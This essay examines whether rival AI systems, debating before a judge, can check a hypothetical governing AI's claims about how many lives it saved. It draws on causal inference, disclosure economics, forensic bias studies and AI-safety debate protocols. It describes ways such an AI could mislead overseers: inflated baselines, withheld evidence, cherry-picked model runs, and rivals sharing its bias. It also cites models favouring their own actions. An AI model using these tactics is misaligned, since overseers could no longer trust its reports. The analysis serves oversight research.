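# Rival AI systems as a check on a governing AI's counterfactual claims

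## What a steward's baseline is and what a rival would contest

A counterfactual claim is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Anyone who takes credit for a good result makes one, usually implicitly. A government that takes credit for falling crime implies that crime would have fallen less, or risen, under another government. Nobody can observe that alternative, so economists, statisticians and epidemiologists have built a field, causal inference, to estimate what would have happened.

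Suppose people entrust the management of much of civilization to one AI system, the steward, and it reports each year how much worse things would have been without it. Readers may have no way to work out for themselves what would have happened otherwise. One possible remedy is to let other AI systems, the steward's rivals, dispute its estimates before a judge, which could be a person, a panel or a weaker AI. No AI system governs in this sense today, so the evidence comes from similar cases, mainly experiments in which language models argue about questions with known answers, and human organisations that have published estimates of their own impact.

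### Outcome, baseline and credit

Suppose infectious disease killed 4.2 million people a year when the steward took over and kills 3.0 million a year ten years later. Everyone accepts both numbers, but they don't show how much the steward contributed. Without the steward, deaths might have fallen anyway as medicine improved, or might have risen.

Getting from the outcome to the contribution takes a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened had the steward not acted. Credit is then the difference between the two:

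credit = observed outcome − counterfactual baseline

with the sign set so that harm averted comes out positive. For deaths, where fewer is better, that means taking the observed number away from the baseline number.

The steward says that new pathogens would have raised deaths to 5.0 million a year, so it claims 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0 million lives a year. A rival looks at the years before the steward took office, when deaths were falling by 2% a year, and extends that decline for ten more years. This gives 4.2 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 3.4 million, and the rival allows the steward 0.4 million. Other baselines are easy to come by:

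| Assumption about the world without the steward | Deaths in year ten | Credit, in lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| New pathogens emerge (the steward) | 5.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Nothing changes | 4.2 million | 1.2 million |
| The earlier 2% annual decline continues (the rival) | 3.4 million | 0.4 million |
| The decline speeds up to 5% a year | 2.5 million | −0.5 million |

The second row is a simple before-and-after comparison. It assumes that a decline already under way would have stopped, so it is less neutral than it looks. In the last row, deaths fall greatly under the steward, but half a million more people die each year than would have died without it.

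Something close to this happened with the Millennium Villages Project, a development programme in rural Africa. A 2012 paper from the project reported that child mortality in its villages had fallen by 7.8% a year, three times the 2.6% in rural areas of the same countries. Demombynes and Prydz, in *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality*, found two faults. The paper had divided the fall by three years, but the midpoints of its two measurement periods were four years apart. Correcting this reduced the 7.8% to 5.9%. The 2.6% also came mostly from years before the project began. More recent surveys showed child mortality falling by 6.4% a year across those countries, faster than in the villages. Child survival had improved in the villages, but the claim that the project had tripled the pace depended on the baseline.

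### What "without the steward" means

Before people can argue about a baseline, they need to agree on the estimand, the exact quantity that the analysis sets out to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) recommends that researchers state it in terms that don't depend on any statistical model. ICH, the body through which drug regulators agree on common standards, defines it for clinical trials as a description of how the same patients would fare under each of the treatments compared.

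The phrase "had the steward not acted" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody fought disease at all, that the health ministries the steward displaced had carried on as before, or that a competitor's AI had got the job. The steward's estimated effect can vary widely depending on which is meant. *Lives saved by Global Fund-supported HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria programs* estimated that by the end of 2007 DOTS, a form of tuberculosis treatment, had saved 1.63 million lives compared with no treatment, and 408,000 compared with the other treatment that patients might have had. Neither figure is mistaken, and the first is four times the second because it uses a different baseline.

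The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, still publishes estimates of this kind. Its *2026 Results Report* (2026) puts the lives saved since 2002 by the programmes it supports at 72 million. The Global Fund's *Results Methodology* uses the credit formula, subtracting the deaths that occurred from the deaths in a hypothetical scenario. The scenario differs by disease. For HIV since 2017, it removes all programmes; for tuberculosis, it leaves every case untreated; and for malaria, it keeps the death rate among people at risk at its 2000 level. The Global Fund also counts a country's full national results, including work that governments and other donors paid for, because it says dividing the credit among partners would require arbitrary assumptions. That choice is defensible and the organisation is open about it, but it means that the 72 million is not an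 estimate of what would have happened without the Global Fund.

Claims about AI have the same problem. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value. One likely reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

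The disease dispute needs a fixed estimand, defined here as the number of people worldwide who would have died of infectious disease in the steward's tenth year if the human institutions it replaced had continued with the same powers and budgets. Under this definition, 5.0 million and 3.4 million are answers to the same question, so at least one of them is wrong.

### Why an honest steward's baseline is still suspect

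The 3.0 million comes from counting deaths, but the baseline is a model's estimate, and any error in it changes the credit by the same number of deaths. If the true baseline were 3.4 million, the steward's estimate would be about 47% too high and its credit would be five times the correct amount.

The steward could do all of this honestly. It presumably acted against new pathogens because it expected them, and it now measures its success against that same expectation. If it overestimated the threat, it did more than the situation needed and then gave itself more credit for doing so. An outsider who sees only the figure of 5.0 million cannot tell this steward from a dishonest one.

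Even people with no reason to mislead can get such estimates badly wrong. In a study METR ran in early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

The closest existing thing to a steward's self-assessment is much smaller in scale. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the company's model Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users and estimated how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI. The average estimate was about 90 minutes, with a time saving of about 80%. Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, and Claude tended to overestimate. The company also warned that it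 could not see the work people do after a conversation ends, and noted that randomised trials had typically found smaller savings. Anthropic was about as candid as a company supplying its own baseline can be, but the baseline is probably still too high.

Using a competitor's model did not prevent inflated estimates when METR (2026) tried a similar method. METR had OpenAI's GPT-5 estimate how long work would have taken without AI, based on 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In most of the 34 cases that people checked, GPT-5's estimate was longer than theirs. Among the likely reasons, GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful whenever the user left without complaining, and it based its estimates on a generic engineer when the real one was a specialist. The inflation came from the method, since GPT-5 had no evident reason to favor Claude.

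There is also evidence that AI models favour their own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes. Models often rated the same action more favourably when the conversation presented it as something they had just done. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files. Simply telling the model that it was the author had little effect. The experiments didn't test counterfactual estimates, so they bear on them only by inference, but a steward judging its own decade in office is in a similar position.

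### Who the rival might be

A rival is an AI system whose task is to contest the steward's baseline. Two quite different systems could fill that role.

One possible rival is a system built by a company or government that wants the steward's job. Such a competitor may have its own data, but it wants the steward to look bad, which only sometimes coincides with wanting the truth. If the judge would accept a baseline of 2.5 million, the competitor has reason to prefer it to 3.4 million. It may also decide that it gains more by not challenging the steward.

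The other is a system trained to win against the steward, with overseers supplying the motive by rewarding successful objections. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes similar training, in which two AI systems argue and the decision of a human or simulated human judge determines the reward. The aim there is to make the trained system itself honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a related use, in which a critic helps a weaker judge decide what reward a stronger model's answer deserves. A trained opponent is not seeking the steward's office. But it learns from the judge's verdicts, including mistaken ones, and if it starts out as a copy of the steward, it may have no knowledge that the steward lacks.

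In the basic procedure, which researchers call debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge in a zero-sum game. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. A steward that reports its own credit to the public, with no rival to answer it, is acting as a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, though they were still wrong on about two questions in five.

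### Refuting a baseline and establishing a better one

If the rival shows that the steward's model counted one pathogen twice, the steward's baseline of 5.0 million is no longer supported. This does not establish the rival's figure of 3.4 million, which assumes that a 2% decline would have continued for another ten years. The steward may be able to challenge that assumption just as effectively, which would leave the judge with an observed outcome but no baseline.

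The Millennium Villages dispute went roughly this way. Paul Pronyk, the paper's lead author, accepted the criticism and withdrew the mortality claim, as Straight Statistics' *Development gurus forced to eat humble pie* recounts. The refutation was complete, but Demombynes and Prydz had allowed that, without the project, the villages might have fared quite differently from the national trend. Later evaluations still disagreed. One compared ten sites with similar villages chosen afterwards and found benefits across health, agriculture and other areas. Another compared a single site in northern Ghana with villages chosen at the start and found mostly null results. In *Reconciling evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project* (2020), Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two are compatible because effects varied between sites and took years to appear. All four disclose that they had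 been involved in the project.

How much this matters depends on what the judge has to decide. If the steward bears the burden of proof, refuting its claim to have saved 2.0 million lives is enough to deny it credit for them. If the judge must choose between keeping the steward and handing its powers to something else, someone must also supply an estimate good enough to act on.

### Five conditions

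The argument for relying on rivals is that a steward gains nothing from a false baseline if a rival will expose it, so a baseline that survives a rival's challenge deserves some trust. Five things have to be true for this to work.

1. The rival gains by exposing errors. A competitor that hopes to share power with the steward may let the 5.0 million pass.
2. The dispute can be narrowed to something checkable. No judge can assess a ten-year model of global disease as a whole, but one might be able to check whether a particular virus was already spreading between people before the steward contained it.
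3. The rival can find the flaw. The error may sit deep in a simulation where no system can locate it with the time and computing power available.
4. The rival has evidence the steward did not supply. Otherwise it can catch bad reasoning from the records, but not bad records.
5. The judge can tell who is right. A correct objection achieves nothing if the steward's reply sounds better.

Critics of the Millennium Villages paper won their dispute without anyone having to rule on it, because the error was simple arithmetic, the survey data were public, and the lead author conceded. Disputes over baselines often end less clearly. *Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives* (McCoy, Jensen and colleagues, 2013) criticised the Global Fund's methods. *Saving Lives in Health* (Low-Beer, Komatsu and Kunii, 2013) replied on the organisation's behalf in the same journal,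 and readers had to decide for themselves.

Buhl and colleagues list assumptions for debate training that overlap with these conditions. Debaters must not hold back strong arguments during training or be able to win with false arguments whose flaws are too hard to find, and human judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis, even for their chosen setting, research work inside an AI company with questions of value left out. Their key assumptions do not include evidence from outside the steward's control. Such evidence would matter a great deal for a steward that runs public health, because the same system may also run the laboratories and keep the death registers.

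## Why opposed interests are expected to bring out facts

Courts, regulators and investors take evidence from people who want a particular answer. Economists have used models to study when a decision maker can safely rely on such evidence. The models are about salesmen, litigants and lobbyists, so they apply to AI systems only by inference. But their assumptions are explicit, so we can ask whether a steward and its rival would meet them.

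### A sceptical judge and one interested party

In the simplest case, a steward might not need a rival. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, for instance because the buyer can check. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

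The same reasoning applies to the disease example. Suppose that when the steward took office, ten new pathogens were suspected of spreading between people, and the steward has surveyed how many actually were. A higher count supports a higher baseline. The steward can publish or withhold the count but cannot fake it. Every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely.

If the judge took silence to mean an average count of 5, a steward with 6 or more would publish. Silence would then mean 5 or fewer, which averages 2.5, so a steward with 3, 4 or 5 would publish too. That leaves 0, 1 and 2, which average 1, so a steward with 2 would publish, and after that a steward with 1. Only a steward with a count of 0 gains nothing by publishing. The judge can therefore treat silence as a count of 0, the worst possible result.

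Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom's proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full facts would. A rational buyer's opinions are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either.

One of the assumptions is easy to meet, since the judge knows that the steward wants a high baseline. It is harder to ensure that reports can't be falsified and that the judge notices when something is missing. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Few people judging a steward could do that. According to *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, unravelling stops working once the receiver is unsure what the sender knows, because silence may then just mean ignorance. A steward that claims never to have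 run the survey creates this doubt.

The volume of evidence is another difficulty. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. If a steward holds a million records and the judge can read only fifty, the judge will see fifty excellent records and learn little about the others.

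### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between parties brings out the facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. The case for a rival is strongest when the decision maker lacks this sophistication and knowledge, and believes the evidence presented without considering what is missing.

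Suppose all the checkable evidence together supports a baseline of 3.8 million deaths. The steward shows only its pathogen survey, and the judge estimates 4.6 million. The rival gains by producing anything that lowers the estimate, such as proof that health ministries had already ordered a vaccine. If the evidence the rival selects lowers it to 3.5 million, the steward has a reason to produce more. Whenever the estimate differs from 3.8 million, one side would prefer 3.8 million and can get it by presenting all the evidence. The exchange can therefore settle only at 3.8 million, even if the judge never suspects either side of withholding evidence.

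Competition between the parties brings out the facts only if their interests are opposed enough that every wrong answer hurts at least one of them. Each party must also have the evidence that helps it, and a rival that sees only what the steward shares cannot reveal what the steward withholds. The judge can be naive about the parties' motives but must be able to draw the right conclusion from the full evidence. Milgrom and Roberts found that when interests are less opposed, competition is generally not enough to lead an unsophisticated judge to the right conclusion.

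Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that a decision maker who knows that the speakers want conflicting things can learn the facts from surprisingly little proof.

Competition may make matters worse if nobody can check the claims being made. *Trust me* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which sellers made unverified claims about their products. Sellers with low-quality products lied more when they competed with each other, even if they were strongly averse to lying and guilt. Buyers did not adjust enough, and their beliefs and purchases were much the same with competition as without it. Competing for a sale is different from disputing a single claim, but the buyers' failure to adjust suggests that a judge might not see through both sides.

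A baseline is only partly checkable. A judge can check death counts, vaccine orders and virus samples, but the claim that a 2% annual decline would have continued for another ten years is an identifying assumption, which the data alone cannot confirm. The theory of disclosure gives good reason to expect rivals to bring out the checkable facts, but much less reason to expect them to settle the assumption.

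### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

The discussion so far has covered only whether anyone will disclose evidence that already exists. Someone also has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire two partisans for this, even though a neutral investigator seems the obvious choice.

A simple version of their model has two searches, one for evidence that the baseline should be higher and one for evidence that it should be lower. Each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The judge cannot see whether anyone searches, so pay depends only on the decision. The judge moves the baseline if only one search finds evidence. If both do, the evidence cancels out and the judge keeps the default, as when neither finds any.

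Paying a neutral investigator when the baseline stays the same would reward doing nothing, so the judge must pay only when it moves. But then an investigator who finds evidence for one side has a reason not to want evidence for the other. To make both searches worthwhile, the judge must pay about 8.3 units whenever the baseline moves, or 3.5 units on average for 2 units of work. Two advocates, each paid only when the decision goes their way, will search for about 4.8 units per win, or 2 units in total on average. If each search succeeds half the time or more, no payment of this kind will get the neutral investigator to do both.

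*Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that depend on the information supplied as well as the decision, and also finds partisan agents cheaper than impartial ones. The case for partisans may be weaker with AI systems, though, because overseers could log every query an AI investigator runs and reward the searching directly, which Dewatripont and Tirole's judge cannot do. A log would still not show whether the system had looked in the right places.

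When the parties have opposed interests, the judge can also learn from one side's failure to produce evidence. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared hearing two parties with letting the arbitrator investigate. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were, because the arbitrator could choose who bore the burden of proof.

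Suppose the steward claims a baseline of 5.0 million, the rival claims 3.4 million, and the two figures are equally likely to be true. The steward knows more because it runs the laboratories, so if its figure is right, it has a 90% chance of holding proof. If the rival's figure is right, the rival has only a 30% chance of holding proof. Neither can forge evidence, and neither produces any. The chance that neither would have proof is 10% if the steward is right and 70% if the rival is right, so the odds are now seven to one in the rival's favour, which is why the burden of proof belongs on the party more likely to have proof.

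The 90% figure is the weak point, because a steward that prevents disasters early will often be right without being able to prove it. For example, a pathogen that it contained in the first week may have left almost no trace. If the steward's real chance of holding proof were also 30%, the judge could infer nothing from its silence.

Listening to partisans also has a drawback. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared the two procedures as statistical estimators. In their model, an adversarial court works from the most favourable evidence each side can find, while an idealised neutral court takes the average of a sample. They found that neither procedure is always better.

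Unequal computing power can mislead a judge even when neither side lies. Suppose defensible models of the disease baseline give death tolls that are normally distributed around 4.0 million, with a standard deviation of 0.4 million. The steward runs 1,000 of them and presents the highest result, which will be about 5.3 million. The rival can run only ten and presents the lowest, about 3.4 million. A judge who averages the two gets more than 4.3 million, which is over 300,000 deaths too high if 4.0 million is correct.

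### When a second adviser adds little

In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision maker consults two experts in turn, who can say whatever they like without proof. This setup is closer to an argument about identifying assumptions than Milgrom's salesman example is. A second expert never helps when both are biased in the same direction, and always helps when they are biased in opposite directions. A single round still does not reveal everything, but adding a chance for rebuttal can lead to full revelation when the experts are opposed. The experts in the model know the truth, and the decision maker knows their biases.

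A competitor that wants the steward's job may fail the test of opposite biases. It wants people to think badly of the steward but well of government by AI. The disease baseline describes government by humans, so a grim estimate helps the competitor's case for the job. It might therefore accept the baseline of 5.0 million and argue that it would have brought the number below 3.0 million. The two systems would then be biased in the same direction without colluding. An opponent that overseers train for the task, with no office to win, would not have this motive.

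Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, studied senders who choose what information to generate, as a company does when it decides which trials to run. They found that more competition can increase or reduce the information revealed, depending on which signals are available to each sender. Roughly, competition cannot reveal less information than collusion if each sender can add any further feasible information, whatever the others do. A rival that can commission its own disease surveys comes close to meeting this condition, but one that has to ask the steward for access does not. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no sender starts out knowing more than the others, whereas the steward does.

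### What to reward the rival for

Suppose the true baseline is 3.4 million, so the steward deserves credit for saving 0.4 million lives but claims 2.0 million. Overseers give the rival a reward of 1 unit for every million it takes off the claim. The rival gets 1.6 units if it persuades the judge of the truth, but 2.5 units if it persuades the judge that the baseline was 2.5 million, which would mean the steward did net harm.

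If the steward instead honestly claims 0.4 million, the rival can still earn 0.9 units by persuading the judge to accept 2.5 million. Because the rival attacks in both cases, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it attacked. Rewarding the rival for agreeing with the steward is worse, because the rival would accept the claim of 2.0 million, and the steward would soon learn that it can claim any figure. Rewarding closeness to the true baseline would be ideal, but scoring forecasts that nobody can verify is itself a problem.

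In the theory of advocates, attacking true claims is part of a rival's role, and the steward can defend those claims with evidence. The attacks do harm when the steward has no checkable evidence for a true claim, which is likely to be common with baselines.

One partial remedy is to fine the rival for objections that the judge rejects. Suppose the judge upholds 80% of sound objections and 30% of unsound ones. A sound objection is then worth making if the fine is less than four times the reward (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4), and an unsound one only if the fine is less than about 0.43 times the reward (0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.43). Any fine between those limits deters unsound objections but not sound ones, provided the rival knows which are which.

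With a weaker judge, who upholds 55% of sound objections and 50% of unsound ones, the fine must be between 1 and 1.22 times the reward. If the judge cannot tell the two apart, no fine will deter unsound objections without also deterring sound ones. Fines also deter some objections that are correct but hard to explain. When the fine equals the reward, a rival that maximizes its expected return raises an objection only if it thinks the judge is more likely than not to uphold it. So a fine can make a rival more honest only where the judge is fairly good at telling who is right.

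### What taking a side does to an estimate

In the models, a party's bias affects only what it chooses to show. An experiment on forensic experts suggests that taking a side can also change the estimate itself. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files on sex offenders. The researchers led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had.

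As Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes, the experts first attended free training on two standard risk-assessment tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99. Three weeks later they met for 15 minutes with a retired lawyer posing as counsel for one side or the other. They then scored three or four files at $100 each.

Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. On the PCL-R, where 30 out of 40 is the usual cutoff for danger, the two sides differed by about three points. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in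 fewer than 3% of pairs.

The effect was smaller for the Static-99, which leaves less to judgment. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports a statistically significant difference in only one of the four cases. Strict scoring rules therefore seem to reduce the effect, but a ten-year disease baseline leaves far more room for judgment than either tool.

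In real trials, lawyers can pick experts who already favor their side. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, stress that random assignment rules out such selection as the explanation for the experiment's results. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, but participants tended to think that other kinds of expert were vulnerable to it, not their own kind. The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show which side's scores moved further, or whether a judge who averaged the two scores would have been roughly correct.

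Even when a score is fixed, allegiance can affect how experts report and interpret it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey by Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues of 109 experts who were asked how they report and interpret results from the Static-99R, a revised version of the tool. Their practices, including which norms they compared an offender with, varied with the side they usually worked for. Choosing the comparison group is very close to choosing a baseline.

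More recent results are mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the accessory prosecution (which represents the victim) or the court had retained them. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly by who had retained them, but the evidence they emphasised did. The defence's experts gave more weight to evidence that undermined the child's statement. Half of the participants had to use a matrix to test each piece of evidence against all the competing hypotheses, which made no significant difference to the ratings or the choice of evidence. In earlier experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, telling experts to consider the evidence on both sides had not removed the bias either.

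## How a long dispute is narrowed to one step a judge can check

When two experts score the same file differently, a judge can compare their scores item by item until he or she finds a difference simple enough to check. Computer scientists have worked out the limits of this approach when the disputed work runs to millions of steps and the judge can carry out only one.

### Finding the first step where two computations differ

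Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, considered a client too weak to run a program, who delegates it to several servers. Their method, refereed delegation, guarantees the client the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote works only if most are. It relies on the fact that if two machines run the same program on the same data and get different results, there must be a step that they began in the same state and ended in different states.

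Suppose the steward and its rival agree on a single disease model, with the same code and data, that runs for 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576. The steward reports a baseline of 5.0 million deaths and the rival reports 3.4 million. The judge asks both for the state of the simulation, meaning everything in the computer's memory, at the halfway point. If the two states match, the parties must have diverged in the second half. If they differ, the judge searches the first half. If the steward went wrong at step 700,000, the search goes like this:

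| Round | Step compared | States match? | Where they diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | No | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Yes | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | Yes | 699,999 to 700,000 |

The judge then runs step 700,000 and sees that the steward's result is wrong. The dispute takes 20 rounds and one check. A model with a billion steps would take 30 rounds, because doubling the number of steps adds only one round.

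A full state can be many gigabytes, so the parties send a hash instead, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the state changes. The hash also commits them, because a party that has sent one can't later produce a different state that matches it. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes an extension to more than two parties in which each search eliminates at least one of them. A judge facing the steward and nine rivals would therefore need at most ten searches.

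*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. Its referee finds the training step where two runs diverge, then the single operation within that step, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With two parties, the total computation is at least twice that of running the program once, but less than ten times. A cryptographic proof from one untrusted party takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program once.

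Arun and colleagues also had to deal with rounding. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and different chips use different orders. Two honest parties could therefore get different results, and the referee would wrongly conclude that one had cheated. A software library that fixes the order solves this, but it makes a small language model take about 60% longer to run. They also note that if every party is dishonest, the referee will catch all but one of them and accept that one's wrong answer.

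The halving search settles whether someone ran an agreed program correctly. It could catch an error like the one in the Millennium Villages paper, which divided by three years instead of four. But the steward and the rival in the disease dispute used different models to reach their figures, so the search has no shared sequence of steps to compare.

### What a weak judge can decide by watching a debate

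*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to settle questions that nobody has written as a program. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say may or may not hold in a given setting.

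"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters chose, not a full comparison of the two places. But a strong debater would have used a different argument if that made it easier to win, so even a short exchange is evidence about the arguments left out. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go players is probably stronger by seeing who wins.

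To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which is the usual definition of a feasible computation. What such a judge can decide depends on the help it gets:

| Help | What the judge can decide | Complexity class |
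|---|---|---|
| None | Questions it can work out itself | P |
| One adviser who supplies evidence | Questions whose answers it can check once it sees them, like a completed sudoku | NP |
| Two opposed debaters | Anything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

The last row comes from the debaters taking turns. In a debate with two statements, the first debater can win if *there is* a statement x such that *for every* reply y, the judge H still accepts the first debater's answer to the question q. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and by a standard theorem, a polynomial number of turns covers all of PSPACE.

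PSPACE limits memory but not time, so its programs can run for a very long time. A program with 300 bits of memory can pass through 2³⁰⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No judge could follow such a run, but the halving search would narrow a dispute about it in 300 rounds to a single step. The same approach works for counting. One debater states how many prime numbers there are in a huge range and in each half of it, the other says which half's count is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

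Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy, since it assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. They also require that debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal. They say there is no point in debating whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The deaths that would have occurred without the steward can never be revealed either.

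"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test of a toy version of the game. The judge, a small neural network, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could adapt its lie as the game went on. This is a good reason to make a steward publish its baseline, and the model behind it, before the rival responds.

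### Keeping the honest side's work manageable

The original theory of debate assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the honest one might need exponentially many steps to defend a true claim. A rival with limited computing power may be unable to take that many. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side does little more work than solving the problem would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed also stays constant as the problem gets longer.

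The simplest of these protocols uses cross-examination. The steward writes out every step of its reasoning, the rival disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The parties and the judge can also question separate copies of each AI system. Because the copies cannot communicate with each other, it is harder for a lying system to give consistent answers.

A step can be a calculation or a question for a person, such as whether a study is badly flawed. One untrusted party can use known methods to prove a result to a weak checker, but in general these methods fail when the computation has to consult human judgment or anything else whose workings nobody can write down. Having two parties compete overcomes this limitation, which is the reason for including a second party.

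The halving search also works only for simulations without randomness, as Irving and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a disease model gives each year a 10% chance of a new pathogen, and the steward presents a run with five new pathogens in ten years. Each year looks plausible on its own, so the judge finds no false step, even though fewer than one run in 600 has at least five. The parties could agree on a random seed in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubted that trained debaters could learn to argue well about a chaotic process this way.

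Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the parties produce the random numbers together. At each step, the steward states a probability, then each side supplies a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If either side chose its number at random, the result is random, so neither can steer it. The rival can stop the process at any step and object to the stated probability, which the judge then tests by repeated sampling.

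This works well only if small errors in the probabilities have limited effect on the final answer. An error of a tenth of a percentage point is too small for the judge to notice easily, but repeated over 1,000 steps it could change the final probability completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit, K, on how much the computation can magnify such errors, and the judge's work grows with K². Epidemic models may have a high K because small differences in transmission compound. The number of judgments can also be constant and still be large. With K equal to 1, the sample size in the published protocol is about 20 million, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose that constant to make a proof work, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

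Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One AI system excludes a study and says there is a 75% chance that a human would find it clearly flawed. The other objects, so human raters look at that study alone, and the first system wins if about three-quarters of them find it clearly flawed. Disputes over baselines often depend on choices like this. But the raters' answers show only what people think of the study, so if people tend to misjudge such studies, the protocol repeats their mistake.

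### How little the judge has to read

People's time is limited, so a debate should require the judge to read as little as possible. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured this reading in bits. Suppose the disputed calculation is a circuit of 2²⁰ logic gates. The steward writes down the output of every gate, and the rival writes the number of one gate whose output it says is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads that number and the steward's one-bit values for the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits.

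The halving search also took 20 rounds for about a million steps because each round fixed one binary digit of the disputed step's number. In cross-examination, the rival writes down the whole number at once.

The main theorem is that a judge can settle a question by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, exactly when the question is in PSPACE/poly. This class is slightly larger than PSPACE and contains every question that a debate of feasible length can decide, so the judge needs to read only a tiny part of any such debate.

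The judge can't do much better than that. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach only about 1,000 different places in the record. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must be able to reach any of them, which requires reading about 20 bits. Choosing some of the places at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

These figures assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would behave this way. Counting bits also leaves out the effort of understanding them, which is probably most of the work for a person judging a disease model.

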